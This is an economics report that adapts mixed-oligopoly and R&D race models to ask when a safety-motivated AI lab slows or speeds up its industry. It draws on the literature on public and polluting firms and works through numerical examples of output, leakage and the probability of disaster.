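# Catastrophe risk in place of consumer surplus: a safety-motivated AI lab in a mixed oligopoly

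## The standard model: a welfare-minded firm among profit-seekers

A mixed oligopoly is a market with a few firms, at least one of which maximises welfare while the others maximise profit. The welfare-minded firm has usually been a state enterprise, such as a public electricity generator that sells into the same grid as private ones, or a former telephone monopoly that now faces competitors. Capuano and De Feo (2006), in *Mixed duopoly, privatization and the shadow cost of public funds*, put state-owned enterprises at 8.5% of GDP in industrialised countries in 1984, and the state sector at 5% by 2000. The welfare-minded firm need not be state-owned, however. Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, a survey of the field, distinguishes public firms from private ones by their objectives, and on a broad reading she counts nonprofit scientific institutions and university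 laboratories as public firms.

An AI developer that weighs the risk of catastrophe against its revenue also has a different objective from its rivals, so mixed oligopoly is a natural place to look for a theory of how it affects its industry. But in the standard model the welfare-minded firm expands its output, which is awkward for anyone who hopes the lab will slow the industry down.

### Quantities, prices and best responses

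Most of the theory uses Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Buyers gain from a lower price, and economists measure their gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. Someone willing to pay up to 10 for a product priced at 6 has a surplus of 4.

Each firm must choose its output based on what it expects its rivals to produce. Its best response is the output that best serves its objective, given theirs. The market is at a Nash equilibrium when every firm is at its best response, so that none can gain by changing its output alone. Reaching this equilibrium requires a lot of reasoning from the people who run the firms. In *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets*, Yi and Wei (2024) instead model firms that reason only a few steps ahead, and find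 that welfare is highest when the welfare-minded firm reasons exactly one step further than its rival. Most of the other literature assumes equilibrium.

Much depends on whether a firm's best response slopes up or down. If a firm cuts back when its rival expands, their choices are strategic substitutes. Output in a Cournot market normally works this way, since a rival's extra units push the price down and make it less worthwhile for the firm to produce another unit. If a firm does more when its rival does more, their choices are strategic complements. Prices often work this way, since a shop can charge more once the shop across the road does. Neither pattern always holds. Cornes and Itaya (2016), in *Alternative Objectives in an Oligopoly Model*, show that under fairly mild conditions the slope depends only on whether a rise in the industry's total output lowers or raises a firm's gain from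 producing a little more itself.

### The welfare objective and its pricing rule

The idea of putting a government firm into an oligopoly goes back to Merrill and Schneider (1966), in *Government Firms in Oligopoly Industries*. In their model, as Capuano and De Feo describe it, the private firms collude, every firm has the same constant costs, and the industry has limited capacity. Adding the government firm lowers the price and raises total output, and every firm still makes a profit. Harris and Wiens (1980), in *Government Enterprise*, found almost no other economic analysis of the problem. Their government firm maximizes consumer surplus plus the profits of all the firms, including its rivals, an objective that has since become standard.

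Write W for this sum. The money that buyers hand over is a loss to them and a gain to the firms, so it cancels, and what remains is the value of the goods to buyers minus the cost of making them:

W = (value to buyers of total output Q) − (production costs of all firms)

Suppose the welfare-minded firm makes one more unit. Its buyer values it at roughly the current price p, and making it costs the firm its marginal cost. The price of all the other units also falls slightly, but this only moves money from firms to buyers and doesn't change W. So W changes by p minus marginal cost. The firm should keep expanding while that difference is positive and stop when price equals marginal cost.

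A profit-seeker stops expanding output sooner than the welfare-minded firm. It too gains p and spends its marginal cost on an extra unit, but it also counts the revenue it loses on its other units when the price falls, and it ignores the equal gain to buyers. It therefore restricts output to a level where the price still exceeds its marginal cost, which is the market failure the welfare-minded firm can repair.

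If all firms have the same constant cost per unit, the welfare-minded firm pushes the price down to that cost, and the private firms, unable to make a profit, produce nothing in equilibrium. De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, avoided this problem by letting each firm's marginal cost rise with its output, so that it is never cheapest for one firm to make everything. Poyago-Theotoky calls this the canonical model of the field.

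### A worked example

Suppose two firms produce q₀ and q₁ units, the price is 12 minus their total output, and each firm's cost is half the square of its output. Marginal cost therefore equals output, so a firm that makes 3 units pays about 3 to make one more.

In the first case, both firms maximise profit. Firm 1 earns (12 − q₀ − q₁)q₁ − q₁²/2, which is greatest when q₁ = (12 − q₀)/3. Firm 0's best response has the same form. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 3 units, so total output is 6 and the price is 6.

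If firm 0 instead maximises welfare, it sets price equal to marginal cost, 12 − q₀ − q₁ = q₀, so its best response becomes q₀ = (12 − q₁)/2. Firm 1's best response is unchanged. The equilibrium is q₀ = 4.8 and q₁ = 2.4, with a total output of 7.2 and a price of 4.8.

The welfare-minded firm raises its output by 1.8 units and its rival cuts output by 0.6, so total output rises by a fifth. Consumer surplus rises from 18 to 25.92. Both firms' profits fall, firm 0's from 13.5 to 11.52 and firm 1's from 13.5 to 8.64. Total welfare therefore rises only from 45 to 46.08.

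The rival's cutback offsets a third of the expansion here. Cornes and Itaya draw on an earlier theorem of Cornes and Hartley showing that, in a wide class of such games, rivals cannot offset all of it. If a changed objective leads one firm to produce more, total output rises, whether the others respond by cutting or by expanding. If it leads the firm to produce less, total output falls. Roughly, the condition is that when the others expand, a firm cuts its own output by less than they expand theirs. In these games, a firm that wants to restrain its industry can therefore lower total output by producing less, though total output is a poor guide to harm if one firm's product is more dangerous than another's.

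Welfare in this market is highest, at 48, when each firm makes 4 units and the price is 4. The welfare-minded firm closes only about a third of the gap between 45 and 48, partly because it produces too much of the output itself. Its last unit costs 4.8, while its rival could have made another for 2.4. Splitting the same 7.2 units evenly would have cost 12.96 in total instead of 14.4.

With more rivals, this waste eventually outweighs the benefit of the extra output, because competition among the private firms already brings total output closer to the best level and leaves the welfare-minded firm less to gain by expanding. De Fraja and Delbono found that with enough private firms in the market, a welfare-maximiser serves welfare better by acting as if it wanted profit. With the demand and costs of the example, it takes three private firms. Total welfare is then 55.84 if the welfare-minded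 firm maximises welfare and 56 if it maximises profit. The difference is tiny, but it doesn't depend on any inefficiency or bad faith on the part of the welfare-minded firm.

Even against a single rival, firm 0 does not achieve the highest welfare by maximising welfare alone. If it gives a weight of 0.8 to welfare and 0.2 to its own profit, it produces about 4.29 units, the rival increases its output to 2.57, and welfare rises slightly to 46.29. Welfare rises because firm 0 produces a little less and the rival replaces part of that output at lower cost. Economists use the same kind of weighted objective for partly privatised firms, and Poyago-Theotoky reports Matsumura's 1998 finding that full state ownership is never the best choice when such a firm competes with a private one. Yi and Wei use a different model, with constant unit costs and limited foresight, and reach the related conclusion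 that welfare can be higher if the planner also gives some weight, positive or negative, to its rival's profit.

The outcome also depends on who moves first and what they can commit to. In Harris and Wiens's model, the government firm announces before anyone produces that it will make up any difference between the private firms' output and a fixed industry target. In the example, the target would be 8. The rival then knows that the price will be 4 whatever it does, so it has no reason to restrict output and expands until its marginal cost is 4. Each firm makes 4 units, and welfare reaches its maximum.

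| What firm 0 does | Firm 0's output | Rival's output | Total | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 45 |
| Maximises welfare | 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 46.08 |
| Weights welfare 0.8, own profit 0.2 | 4.29 | 2.57 | 6.86 | 5.14 | 46.29 |
| Announces a total of 8 and fills the gap | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 48 |

The rival has the same costs and the same motive in every row, but its output ranges from 2.4 to 4. Its behavior depends at least as much on what the welfare-minded firm can credibly promise as on that firm's objective, and credibility is a strong assumption. Harris and Wiens themselves point out that if the government firm has to find the right target by trial and error, rivals who understand the procedure have an incentive to underproduce to steer it towards a higher price.

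### Races, contests and externalities

AI labs sell a product, but they also compete to reach a goal first, and output is an awkward way to describe that competition. In a race for a prize, several firms spend effort on the same goal, and the first to reach it wins the prize, V. The runner-up gets nothing, even if it spent just as much. A patent is the textbook example.

Since nobody knows in advance who will win, a model of a race needs a contest function, a rule that turns relative effort into odds of winning. In the simplest version a lab's chance is its own speed divided by the sum of all the labs' speeds. A lab with a speed of 2 against a rival with a speed of 1 wins two times in three. If both double their speed, the odds stay exactly where they were and both labs have paid more. From the labs' own point of view that extra spending is pure waste, and yet neither can safely be the one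 to stop. (Society may get the invention sooner, which can be worth something.)

Economists have already modeled welfare-minded firms in races of this kind, and found that such a firm can either reduce or increase research investment. Poyago-Theotoky explains that the profit motive leads firms in a patent race to invest too much. She reports a 1993 model by Delbono and Denicolò in which a public firm competes with a private one. Both invest less than two profit-seeking firms would, and welfare rises. This result holds only when patents are strong. When imitation is easy, firms invest too little because each would rather copy than fund its own research, and the public firm helps by doing the research that other firms won't.

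The welfare-minded firm counteracts what the profit-seekers get wrong and has no built-in tendency to expand. It produces more in the output market, where they produce too little, and spends less in the patent race, where they spend too much. In Delbono and Denicolò's model, however, the benefit of spending less is the research money saved, because the model includes no harm to people from a race that goes too fast.

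Modelling that possibility requires the idea of an externality, an effect of someone's choice on other people that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. Smoke from a factory is the usual example. The price of the factory's goods covers the owner's coal and labour but not the harm to the neighbours' health. By moving fast, a racing lab may raise the chance of an accident that would harm everyone, and it may also push its rivals to go faster. Together these two effects make up the race externality.

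### Why the standard objective fits an AI lab badly

The welfare sum W counts only the people who buy the product and the people who own the firms. In a market for electricity or telephone calls, that may be nearly everyone affected. It is a bad approximation for a technology whose main danger is an accident, because an accident would also harm people who neither buy the product nor own a firm. Their losses are not part of any firm's costs, and they don't reduce demand, because these people aren't customers.

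Fear of a disaster probably would not reduce what the public pays for AI, or would reduce it by far less than the danger warrants. A customer who cancels a subscription gives up the whole benefit of the service and leaves the probability of a disaster practically unchanged, so it can be rational to keep paying full price for a product one would rather nobody had built. Consumer surplus then counts the subscription as a gain and leaves out the risk to the customer and everyone else.

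A lab that maximised W would therefore do what firm 0 does in the example. Because its rivals hold back output to keep prices up, it would deploy more, at lower prices, until the price equalled its own marginal cost. If each unit carries some risk to outsiders, the lab trying hardest to do good by this measure may add the most risk.

The problem is how welfare is measured, and the theory allows a better measure. Poyago-Theotoky refers only to "a notion of social welfare", and she names environmental damage as an area where a public firm that takes external costs into account may do some good. For an AI lab, the obvious fix is to subtract the expected harm from catastrophe, including harm to people outside the market. The lab should then no longer set output where price equals marginal production cost, and whether it should produce more or less than a profit-seeker depends on how large the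 harm is.

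## What changes when output causes harm: lessons from polluting industries

Economists have been subtracting pollution from the welfare-minded firm's objective since at least the early 2000s. One practical reason is that state-owned firms are common in electricity, oil and air travel, which are also among the industries that most worry environmental policymakers (Gil-Moltó and Varvarigos, 2014, *Environmental Investments in Mixed vs Private Oligopoly*). Economists usually ask whether the government should privatise such a firm. Privatisation would make it another profit-seeker, so the answer depends on comparing the market with and without a firm whose objective includes harm. Anyone judging a safety-motivated lab, an AI developer whose objective includes the expected harm from catastrophe, has to make the same comparison.

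### The worked example with harm added

Take the two firms from the earlier example, where the price is 12 minus total output and each firm's marginal cost equals its own output. Now suppose that every unit, whichever firm makes it, does harm worth d to people outside the market. (The figures for this example are worked for this text and don't come from a published paper.) Firm 0 still maximises welfare, but welfare now includes the harm:

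W = (value to buyers of total output Q) − (production costs of both firms) − dQ

Firm 0 now stops expanding while the price is still above its marginal cost by exactly d, which gives the best response q₀ = (12 − d − q₁)/2. The rival ignores the harm, so its best response is still q₁ = (12 − q₀)/3. Solving the two together gives

q₀ = (24 − 3d)/5,  q₁ = (12 + d)/5,  Q = (36 − 2d)/5.

| Harm per unit (d) | Firm 0's output | Rival's output | Total | Price | Welfare after harm | Welfare after harm if both firms maximise profit |
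|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 46.08 | 45 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 27 | 27 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 10.08 | 9 |

Two profit-seeking firms produce 6 units in total, however large the harm is. Firm 0 raises total output above 6 when d is below 3 and lowers it below 6 when d is above 3. When d is exactly 3, firm 0 behaves like a profit-seeker.

The threshold is the markup, the gap between price and marginal cost, that two profit-seekers would charge. Here it is 3, because they sell at 6 a unit that costs 3 to make. A profit-seeker holds back output to keep the price up, and firm 0 holds it back to avoid harm. When the harm equals the markup, both motives lead to the same output, so at d = 3 the profit-seekers already produce the best possible total by accident. The rule also holds for other demand curves, because adding one unit from firm 0 to a market with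 only profit-seekers raises welfare if the markup is larger than the harm.

A bigger market usually means a bigger markup. If the most any buyer would pay were 24 instead of 12, the profit-seekers' markup would be 6, and a firm facing harm of 3 per unit would expand. Lambertini and Tampieri (2015), in *Incentives, performance and desirability of socially responsible firms in a Cournot oligopoly*, find a similar pattern with a somewhat different objective. Their responsible firm cares about its profit, its own pollution and consumer surplus. In a large enough market, its concern for consumers raises its output more than its concern about pollution lowers it, so it competes more aggressively than its profit-seeking rivals. If the same holds for AI, growing demand will push a lab with this kind of objective to expand unless its estimate of the harm grows too.

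Firm 0 can also achieve only so much by cutting its output. At d = 8 it shuts down, and the rival, alone in the market, makes 4 units. If the harm is greater, firm 0 has no output left to withdraw. At d = 12 the best total would be zero, but the rival still makes 4. By leaving the market, firm 0 lowers total output by only a third, from 6 to 4.

### Leaving consumer surplus out

A lab that worries about catastrophe need not care whether its customers get a bargain. Suppose that firm 0 maximises its own profit minus d times total output, leaving out both consumer surplus and the rival's profit. Its best response becomes q₀ = (12 − d − q₁)/3, and the equilibrium is

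q₀ = 3 − 3d/8,  q₁ = 3 + d/8,  Q = 6 − d/4.

The threshold has disappeared. Any positive d takes the total below 6, however small it is compared with the markup.

When the price falls, firm 0 loses revenue on its other units. This loss cancels out of the full welfare sum, but it counts when the firm considers only its own profit. At the profit-seekers' equilibrium, the loss is 3 for each extra unit, which equals the harm per unit at which a full welfare-maximiser stops raising industry output. Dropping consumer surplus therefore restrains firm 0 at that equilibrium as much as keeping consumer surplus and adding harm of 3 per unit. If firm 0 drops consumer surplus and also counts harm of 3 per unit, total output falls to 5.25. A firm that kept the full welfare sum would need to believe the harm was 4.875 per unit to reach the same total.

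Another objective has the opposite effect. Ferreira and Ferreira (2016), in *Environmental taxation*, compare a public firm that maximises social welfare with one that maximises consumer surplus plus its own profit, in a market where the government taxes pollution. In the worked example, without a tax, the second kind of firm expands output a great deal because it counts what buyers gain from a lower price on every unit, including the rival's, but leaves out the rival's matching loss. With no harm, it makes 6 units and sells the last one for less than it cost to make. If it also subtracts harm, it behaves like a profit-seeker only when harm reaches 6 per unit, twice the earlier threshold.

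| What firm 0 maximises | Total output at d = 0 | At d = 3 | At d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Consumer surplus and both firms' profits, minus harm | 7.2 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Consumer surplus and own profit, minus harm | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Own profit, minus harm | 6 | 5.25 | 4.5 |

The last three firms care equally about harm, but at d = 3 one expands the industry, one leaves it unchanged and one shrinks it. Knowing how seriously a safety-motivated lab takes the danger is therefore not enough to predict what it will do. A lab that also sees cheap, wide access to AI as part of its mission has something like consumer surplus in its objective. According to Iannucci and Tampieri, models of environmentally responsible firms commonly combine the two concerns, including both a share of consumer surplus and part of the firm's own emissions.

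Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic vs. altruistic Corporate Social Responsibility*, compare the two main objectives, using parcel delivery as an example. One committed firm maximises welfare, so it charges its marginal cost plus whatever environmental damage its customers haven't already taken into account, as if it had imposed a pollution tax on itself. The other maximises profit minus a share of the environmental cost, so it adds that share to the usual markup. This can reduce output too much, since the markup alone already holds output down. In their example with d = 3, leaving out consumer surplus lowers welfare from 27 to 26.02, because buyers and the firms together lose more than the reduction in harm is worth.

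Whether the same criticism applies to an AI lab depends on d. At d = 6, welfare is 9.56 when one firm maximises profit minus harm, compared with 9 when both firms seek profit and 10.08 when one firm maximises full welfare.

### How much of a cut rivals replace

Leakage is the share of one firm's cutback that its rivals make up by expanding. In the worked example it is one third for any level of harm and every objective in the table, because it depends on the rival's best response, not on why firm 0 cuts output.

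Leakage grows with the number of rivals. With n profit-seeking rivals and the same demand and costs, it is n/(n + 2), so three rivals replace three fifths of a cut and ten replace five sixths. Leakage also depends on costs. In *Pollution Tax, Partial Privatization and Environment*, Pal and Saha work through a case close to the example, with identical products, harm proportional to output and no way to clean up, but with the same constant cost per unit for both firms. When the public firm is fully public and there is no tax, its output falls by two units for each unit of harm and the private firm's output rises by one, so leakage is one half. With zero harm the private firm would produce nothing, so it operates only because the public firm holds back its output.

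In that case, total output still maximizes welfare as long as both firms stay in the market. The public firm cuts its output until the price covers production cost plus harm, and because both firms have the same production costs, it doesn't matter which of them makes the goods. Leakage reduces the public firm's market share but not welfare.

The result is worse when marginal costs rise with output. In the worked example, with three private rivals and harm of 4 per unit, all four firms would make 2 units each if firm 0 maximised profit. If firm 0 instead maximises full welfare, it cuts its output to 0.57, and the total falls from 8 to 7.43. Harm falls, but welfare also falls, from 24 to 23.84, because the rivals' replacement units cost much more to make than the units firm 0 gave up. For any harm below 5.2 per unit, firm 0 would do at least as well for society by maximising profit. De Fraja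 and Delbono's finding that a crowded market may be better off without a welfare-maximiser therefore also applies when that firm produces less than it would to maximise profit.

So far every unit has been equally harmful. If rivals' units are more harmful than firm 0's, a cut by firm 0 can increase total harm through leakage. With one rival and leakage of one third, a cut reduces harm as long as the rival's units are less than three times as harmful as firm 0's. The limit falls to about 1.7 times with three rivals and 1.2 times with ten. A lab that believes its rivals are much more dangerous than itself therefore has a reason not to hold back, even in a model without a race.

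It also matters whether firm 0 foresees the leakage. An own-harm objective subtracts only the harm caused by the lab's own systems, while a total-harm objective subtracts expected harm from any lab's systems. If the two firms choose their output simultaneously, both objectives lead to the same output here, because firm 0 takes the rival's output as given. If firm 0 instead commits to its output first, and maximises profit minus harm with d = 3, it makes 2.14 units with an own-harm objective. With a total-harm objective it makes more, 2.57 units, because it knows that each unit it gives up removes only two thirds of a unit from the market.

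### A firm that can produce more cleanly

In the examples, firm 0 can reduce harm only by producing less. *Privatization and the Environment* (Cato 2008) lets firms choose their emissions as well as their output, though lower emissions make production more expensive. One public firm competes with several private firms that have the same technology. The private firms ignore the damage from emissions and maximise profit, while the public firm maximises welfare net of that damage.

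As pollution does more damage, the public firm makes its production cleaner. Cleaner units cost it more to make, so it makes fewer, the private firms make more, and total output falls. Cato then considers a market with enough private firms that privatisation would be better if pollution did no harm. He shows that above some level of harm, keeping the public firm is better.

This result is more favourable than that of the three-rival example, largely because of an assumption about the private firms. In Cato's model, each private firm emits a fixed amount however much it produces. Production that moves to these firms therefore adds no pollution, and it even does some good because profit-seekers produce too little. In the three-rival example, every replacement unit brings its own harm. Cato's model is closer to AI if the danger lies mainly in developing a powerful system at all, because a rival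 that picks up the careful lab's customers then adds little to it. If the danger depends on how widely people use these systems, the rival adds a good deal, and the three-rival example is closer.

Cato also lets new private firms enter the market whenever they can cover their costs. Leakage is then complete, because as harm grows and the public firm cuts back, new firms replace all of the lost output. But if all firms have the same technology, a market with the public firm is still better than one without it. The public firm is larger than a private one and no dirtier, so it displaces dirtier firms.

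Gil-Moltó and Varvarigos study a similar choice, in which firms can switch to a cleaner method of production and the government taxes emissions. In their model, the public firm always chooses a cleaner method than its private rivals. At the lowest tax the model allows, and with no clean-up by the government, a private firm emits one unit of pollution per unit of output and the public firm emits one ninth of a unit. Even so, privatising the public firm lowers total pollution when there are few private rivals, because the industry produces less. With many rivals, output and pollution both rise. For numbers in between, output falls but pollution rises.

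### How a careful firm changes regulation

Many of these papers include a government that regulates the whole industry, and the regulation it chooses depends on the kind of firm it regulates.

Garzón San Felipe and Bárcena Ruiz (2006), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Environmental Policy*, model one public firm that competes with n private ones while the government sets a pollution tax. Firms can pay to reduce their emissions, and the public firm counts the environmental damage in full. The mixed market still produces and pollutes more than a market of profit-seekers, because the public firm also counts consumer surplus. Dong, Bárcena-Ruiz and Garzón (2019), in *Privatization and environmental policy in a mixed oligopoly*, restate the model with equal cost and damage parameters. Under their formulas, with one private rival, total output is about 9% higher in the mixed market and emissions are about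 4% higher. The government also sets a lower tax in the mixed market, because private firms facing an aggressive public competitor already produce little and a tax would cut their output further. The government does better to privatise the public firm once there are five or more private rivals.

A lower tax can undo the good that a careful firm does. Kato (2010), in *Partial privatization and environmental policies*, compares a public firm that counts pollution with one that counts only consumer surplus and the firms' profits. Demand and production costs have the same form as in the worked example, but firms can also pay to clean up, and damage rises with the square of total emissions. If the highest price any buyer would pay is again 12 and the public firm is fully state-owned, Kato's formulas give the following results.

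| | Public firm counts pollution | Public firm ignores pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per unit of pollution | 1.5 | 1.96 |
| Public firm's emissions | 1.5 | 2.06 |
| Private firm's emissions | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Total emissions | 2.25 | 2.11 |
| Welfare | 38.25 | 38.01 |

The careful firm emits less than the careless one, but the government responds with a lower tax, so the private firm cleans up less and total emissions rise.

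Pal and Saha find the same result in simulations where the products differ somewhat and the government can sell part of the public firm. In one typical case, if the public firm cares about pollution, the best tax is 1.43 and environmental damage is 4.70. If it doesn't, the best tax is 1.75 and damage is 4.56. They conclude that a firm's concern for the environment doesn't guarantee a cleaner environment. That concern also changes the effect of partial privatisation. If the public firm ignores pollution, selling the share that maximises welfare also maximises damage. If the firm does care, selling the welfare-maximising share generally reduces damage below its level before the sale.

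Welfare is still slightly higher with the careful firm in these comparisons, where the government knows the damage exactly and accepts a little more pollution in return for more output. A real government could easily relax too far, particularly if it took the careful firm's conduct as evidence that the rest of the industry was safe. Officials would make the same mistake if they saw one responsible AI lab and decided that the industry could regulate itself.

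When a binding quota replaces the tax, the two public firms in Kato's model behave identically. Every firm emits exactly what the quota allows, so counting the damage gives the public firm no further reason to change its output. Similarly, a limit on development speed that binds every lab might leave a careful lab and a careless one moving at the same speed.

All these models assume that the public firm acts on its assigned objective. Actual state firms have a mixed record. Pal and Saha cite a 2013 study by Chang and colleagues in which state-owned firms in China's most polluting industries invested more in reducing pollution than private ones did. They also cite a 1996 study by Hettige and colleagues of pulp and paper plants in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Thailand, where state-owned plants polluted much more per unit of output. Public ownership evidently doesn't determine how a firm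 behaves, and there is no obvious reason why a lab's founding charter would.

### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

A factory's smoke comes from making the goods it sells, but the danger from an AI lab is much less closely tied to its sales. A lab could double the use of an old, well-understood model and add little to the risk of catastrophe, or sell nothing while training a system that nobody knows how to control. The speed of development is therefore a better measure of the risk a lab creates than its output. Rivals may also respond differently to a change in speed than to a change in output. In the output models, they always expand when the careful firm cuts back, because the price rises. When a lab slows down, its rivals may hurry to take the lead or may feel less need to rush.

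Care also has different consequences in an AI race. In the pollution models, the public firm pays to clean up while it continues to sell, so care costs it money and perhaps some market share. Testing a new AI system takes time, which makes a lab less likely to finish the race first.

The biggest difference between a polluting industry and an AI race is that a race has a winner. A polluting firm that cuts its output from 4.8 units to 3 still has a business, and its rival's extra 0.6 units are the same goods with the same harm. A lab that slows down may lose the whole prize, V, and control of the technology to a rival, and the danger then depends on how careful that rival is. The break-even ratios for leakage capture only part of this problem, because they concern a few extra units from a dirtier producer.

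Pollution also accumulates unit by unit, so a regulator can measure it and adjust the tax from year to year. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and before one happens a reckless lab and a careful one may look much the same from outside. A model of when a safety-motivated lab slows its industry has to replace output with speed, and harm per unit with a probability of disaster that depends on how fast the labs race and which one wins.

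## A race model with one safety-motivated lab

Suppose two labs race for one prize, and only one of them cares whether a disaster happens. This model is an illustration made for this report. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and aren't estimates of any real lab's risk.

### Two labs and one prize

The two labs are the careful lab and the rival, with speeds x₀ and x₁. Speed covers anything that gets a lab to the goal sooner, such as more chips or researchers, and each unit costs 1. The prize V is worth 100. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total speed, as in the simplest contest function. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) shows that contests of this family are equivalent to certain patent races, which is some evidence that the rule isn't too specialized.

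The rival counts only the prize and its own costs, so it maximises

V × x₁/(x₀ + x₁) − x₁.

Suppose for now that the careful lab does the same. If a lab adds one unit of speed, its chance of winning rises by roughly the other lab's speed divided by the square of total speed. When both run at 25, that is 25/2,500, or one percentage point. With a prize of 100, this is worth 1, which is what the unit costs, so neither lab gains by changing its speed. This is the only equilibrium. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a general formula for such contests, including those where contestants value the prize differently. When both labs value the prize at 100, the formula gives a speed of 25 each.

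Each lab then wins half the time, spends 25, and keeps an expected profit of 25.

Now add the danger. The probability of disaster is

0.05 + g × (the rival's chance of winning) + k × (x₀ + x₁).

The safety gap g is how much higher the probability of disaster is if the rival wins than if the careful lab wins. With g = 0.10, and ignoring the effect of speed, the probability of disaster is 5% if the careful lab wins and 15% if the rival wins. The pace effect k is how much the probability of disaster rises when any lab increases its speed by one unit, whoever wins. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a model around a similar effect, in which each lab bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds.

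The loss from a disaster, D, is 1,000, or ten times the prize. The careful lab has a total-harm objective, so it maximises

V × (its chance of winning) − D × (the probability of disaster) − x₀.

The safety-motivated lab wants the prize as much as its rival does. The 5% risk that applies whoever wins is a constant in the lab's objective, so it doesn't affect the lab's speed.

### When the careful lab runs slower

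The careful lab differs from its rival in what it stands to gain by winning and in what it pays for speed.

For the rival, winning is worth 100 and a unit of speed costs 1. For the careful lab, winning is worth 100 plus the harm it prevents by keeping the rival from winning. That harm is Dg = 1,000 × 0.10 = 100, so the careful lab's total stake is 200. Linster (1993), in *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior*, analysed a general form of contests in which a loser cares who wins.

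The careful lab also counts the expected harm from speed. Each unit of speed adds Dk of expected harm to the 1 the lab spends. If k = 0.002, the harm is 2 and the total is 3, compared with 1 for its rival. The careful lab's stake is then twice its rival's, but its total per unit of speed is three times as large, so it runs at two thirds of its rival's speed.

To get the general result, set each lab's gain from one more unit of speed equal to the cost:

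Careful lab: (V + Dg) × x₁/(x₀ + x₁)² = 1 + Dk

Rival: V × x₀/(x₀ + x₁)² = 1

Dividing the first line by the second and rearranging gives

x₀/x₁ = (1 + Dg/V)/(1 + Dk).

The careful lab runs slower than its rival when this ratio is below 1, which happens when kV is greater than g. It runs faster when g is greater than kV.

D has dropped out of the comparison, so how much the lab minds a disaster determines how far it moves from a profit-seeker's speed, but not in which direction. Two labs with the same technology and the same beliefs about g and k will both slow down or both speed up, even if one cares a hundred times more about catastrophe.

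In the even race, where each lab's speed is 25, an extra unit of speed from the careful lab takes one percentage point of the winning chance away from the rival. That lowers the probability of disaster by g/V, or 0.1 percentage points, but the extra speed also raises it by k. The net effect is to raise the probability if k is 0.002 and lower it if k is 0.0005. D multiplies both effects equally, so it doesn't change which one is larger. If g and k were both zero, neither lab's choices would affect the probability of disaster, and the careful lab would race exactly like its rival, however large D was. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a model of when to deploy: if a disaster harms both players equally whoever causes it, its size doesn't affect the decision.

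If neither lab cared about safety, both would run at 25, for a total speed of 50. With k = 0.002, the careful lab runs at 16 and the rival at 24. Total speed falls to 40, and the probability of disaster falls from 20% to 19%. With k = 0.0005, the careful lab runs at 32.7 and the rival at 24.5. Total speed rises to 57.1, but the probability of disaster still falls, from 12.5% to 12.1%. At k = 0.001, the two effects balance and both labs still run at 25.

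So the lab reduces the danger in both cases, once by slowing the industry and once by hurrying it. This holds generally with two labs. The rival's condition implies that, in equilibrium, total speed equals V times the careful lab's chance of winning. If we write s for that chance, the probability of disaster becomes

0.05 + g(1 − s) + kVs.

A higher s lowers the part of the risk that depends on who wins and raises the part that depends on pace. If kV is greater than g, a smaller s makes the world safer, and the careful lab reduces s by choosing to run slower. If g is greater than kV, a larger s makes the world safer, and the lab increases s by running faster. A careful lab that knows g and k therefore never makes things worse in this model.

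Adjusting the careful lab's speed for safety doesn't reduce risk much either. When k = 0.002, it lowers risk from 20% to 19%, and even if D were infinite, risk would fall only to 18.3%. The lab reduces risk more by building safer systems. If a lab as dangerous as the rival took its place, two profit-seekers would again run at 25 each, and risk would be 25%. Building safer systems while racing like any profit-seeker lowers that to 20%.

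### The size of the prize

With k = 0.0005 and g = 0.10, the rule implies that the careful lab runs faster than its rival when the prize V is below 200 and slower when it is above 200. A larger prize makes both labs run faster, and when both are already running fast, an extra unit of speed barely changes who wins but still adds k to the danger.

A bigger prize makes the careful lab hold back relative to its rival, whereas a bigger market made the responsible firm in the pollution models expand. The probability of disaster still rises from 12.1% at V = 100 to 19.5% at V = 400, where the careful lab runs at 83 and the rival at 99.

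The comparison between g and kV also doesn't depend much on the exact contest function. Any profit-seeker adds speed until the expected gain from the last unit equals its cost of 1, which means that unit raises its chance of winning by 1/V. At the profit-seekers' equilibrium, the careful lab therefore always weighs g/V against k.

### The rival's response

The rival slows down slightly in both examples, to 24 when the careful lab slows and to 24.5 when it speeds up. Its best response is

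x₁ = √(100x₀) − x₀,

which is greatest, at 25, when the careful lab also runs at 25. If the careful lab falls behind, the rival can win comfortably with less effort. If the careful lab pulls ahead, the rival has less chance of winning and gives up some of the chase. A close race makes the rival run hardest.

Leakage was one third in the output example, but it is therefore negative here. When the careful lab cuts its speed by 9 units, the rival cuts its own by 1. The race is a Cournot market in which buyers always spend 100 in total, so the price is 100 divided by total output, and each firm's revenue is 100 times its share of total output. With this demand, a firm's best response slopes up when its rival is small and down when its rival is large.

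### Which disasters the lab counts

In a race, a lab with an own-harm objective can behave in the opposite way from a lab with a total-harm objective. A lab with an own-harm objective tries to make sure that its own systems do no harm, which many people would say is a responsible lab's duty.

If k is zero, pace alone does no damage. Two profit-seekers then run at 25 each, and the probability of disaster is 10%. Suppose the careful lab replaces one of them and subtracts only the harm from its own systems. If it wins, it has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss of 50 reduces the value of winning from 100 to 50. It runs at 11.1, half its rival's speed of 22.2, and wins a third of the time.

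The chance of a disaster from its own systems falls from 2.5% to 1.7%. But the rival now wins two thirds of the time, and the chance of a disaster from the rival's systems rises from 7.5% to 10%. Total risk goes up from 10% to 11.7%. (If D were 2,000 or more, winning would be worth nothing to the own-harm lab and it would leave the race.)

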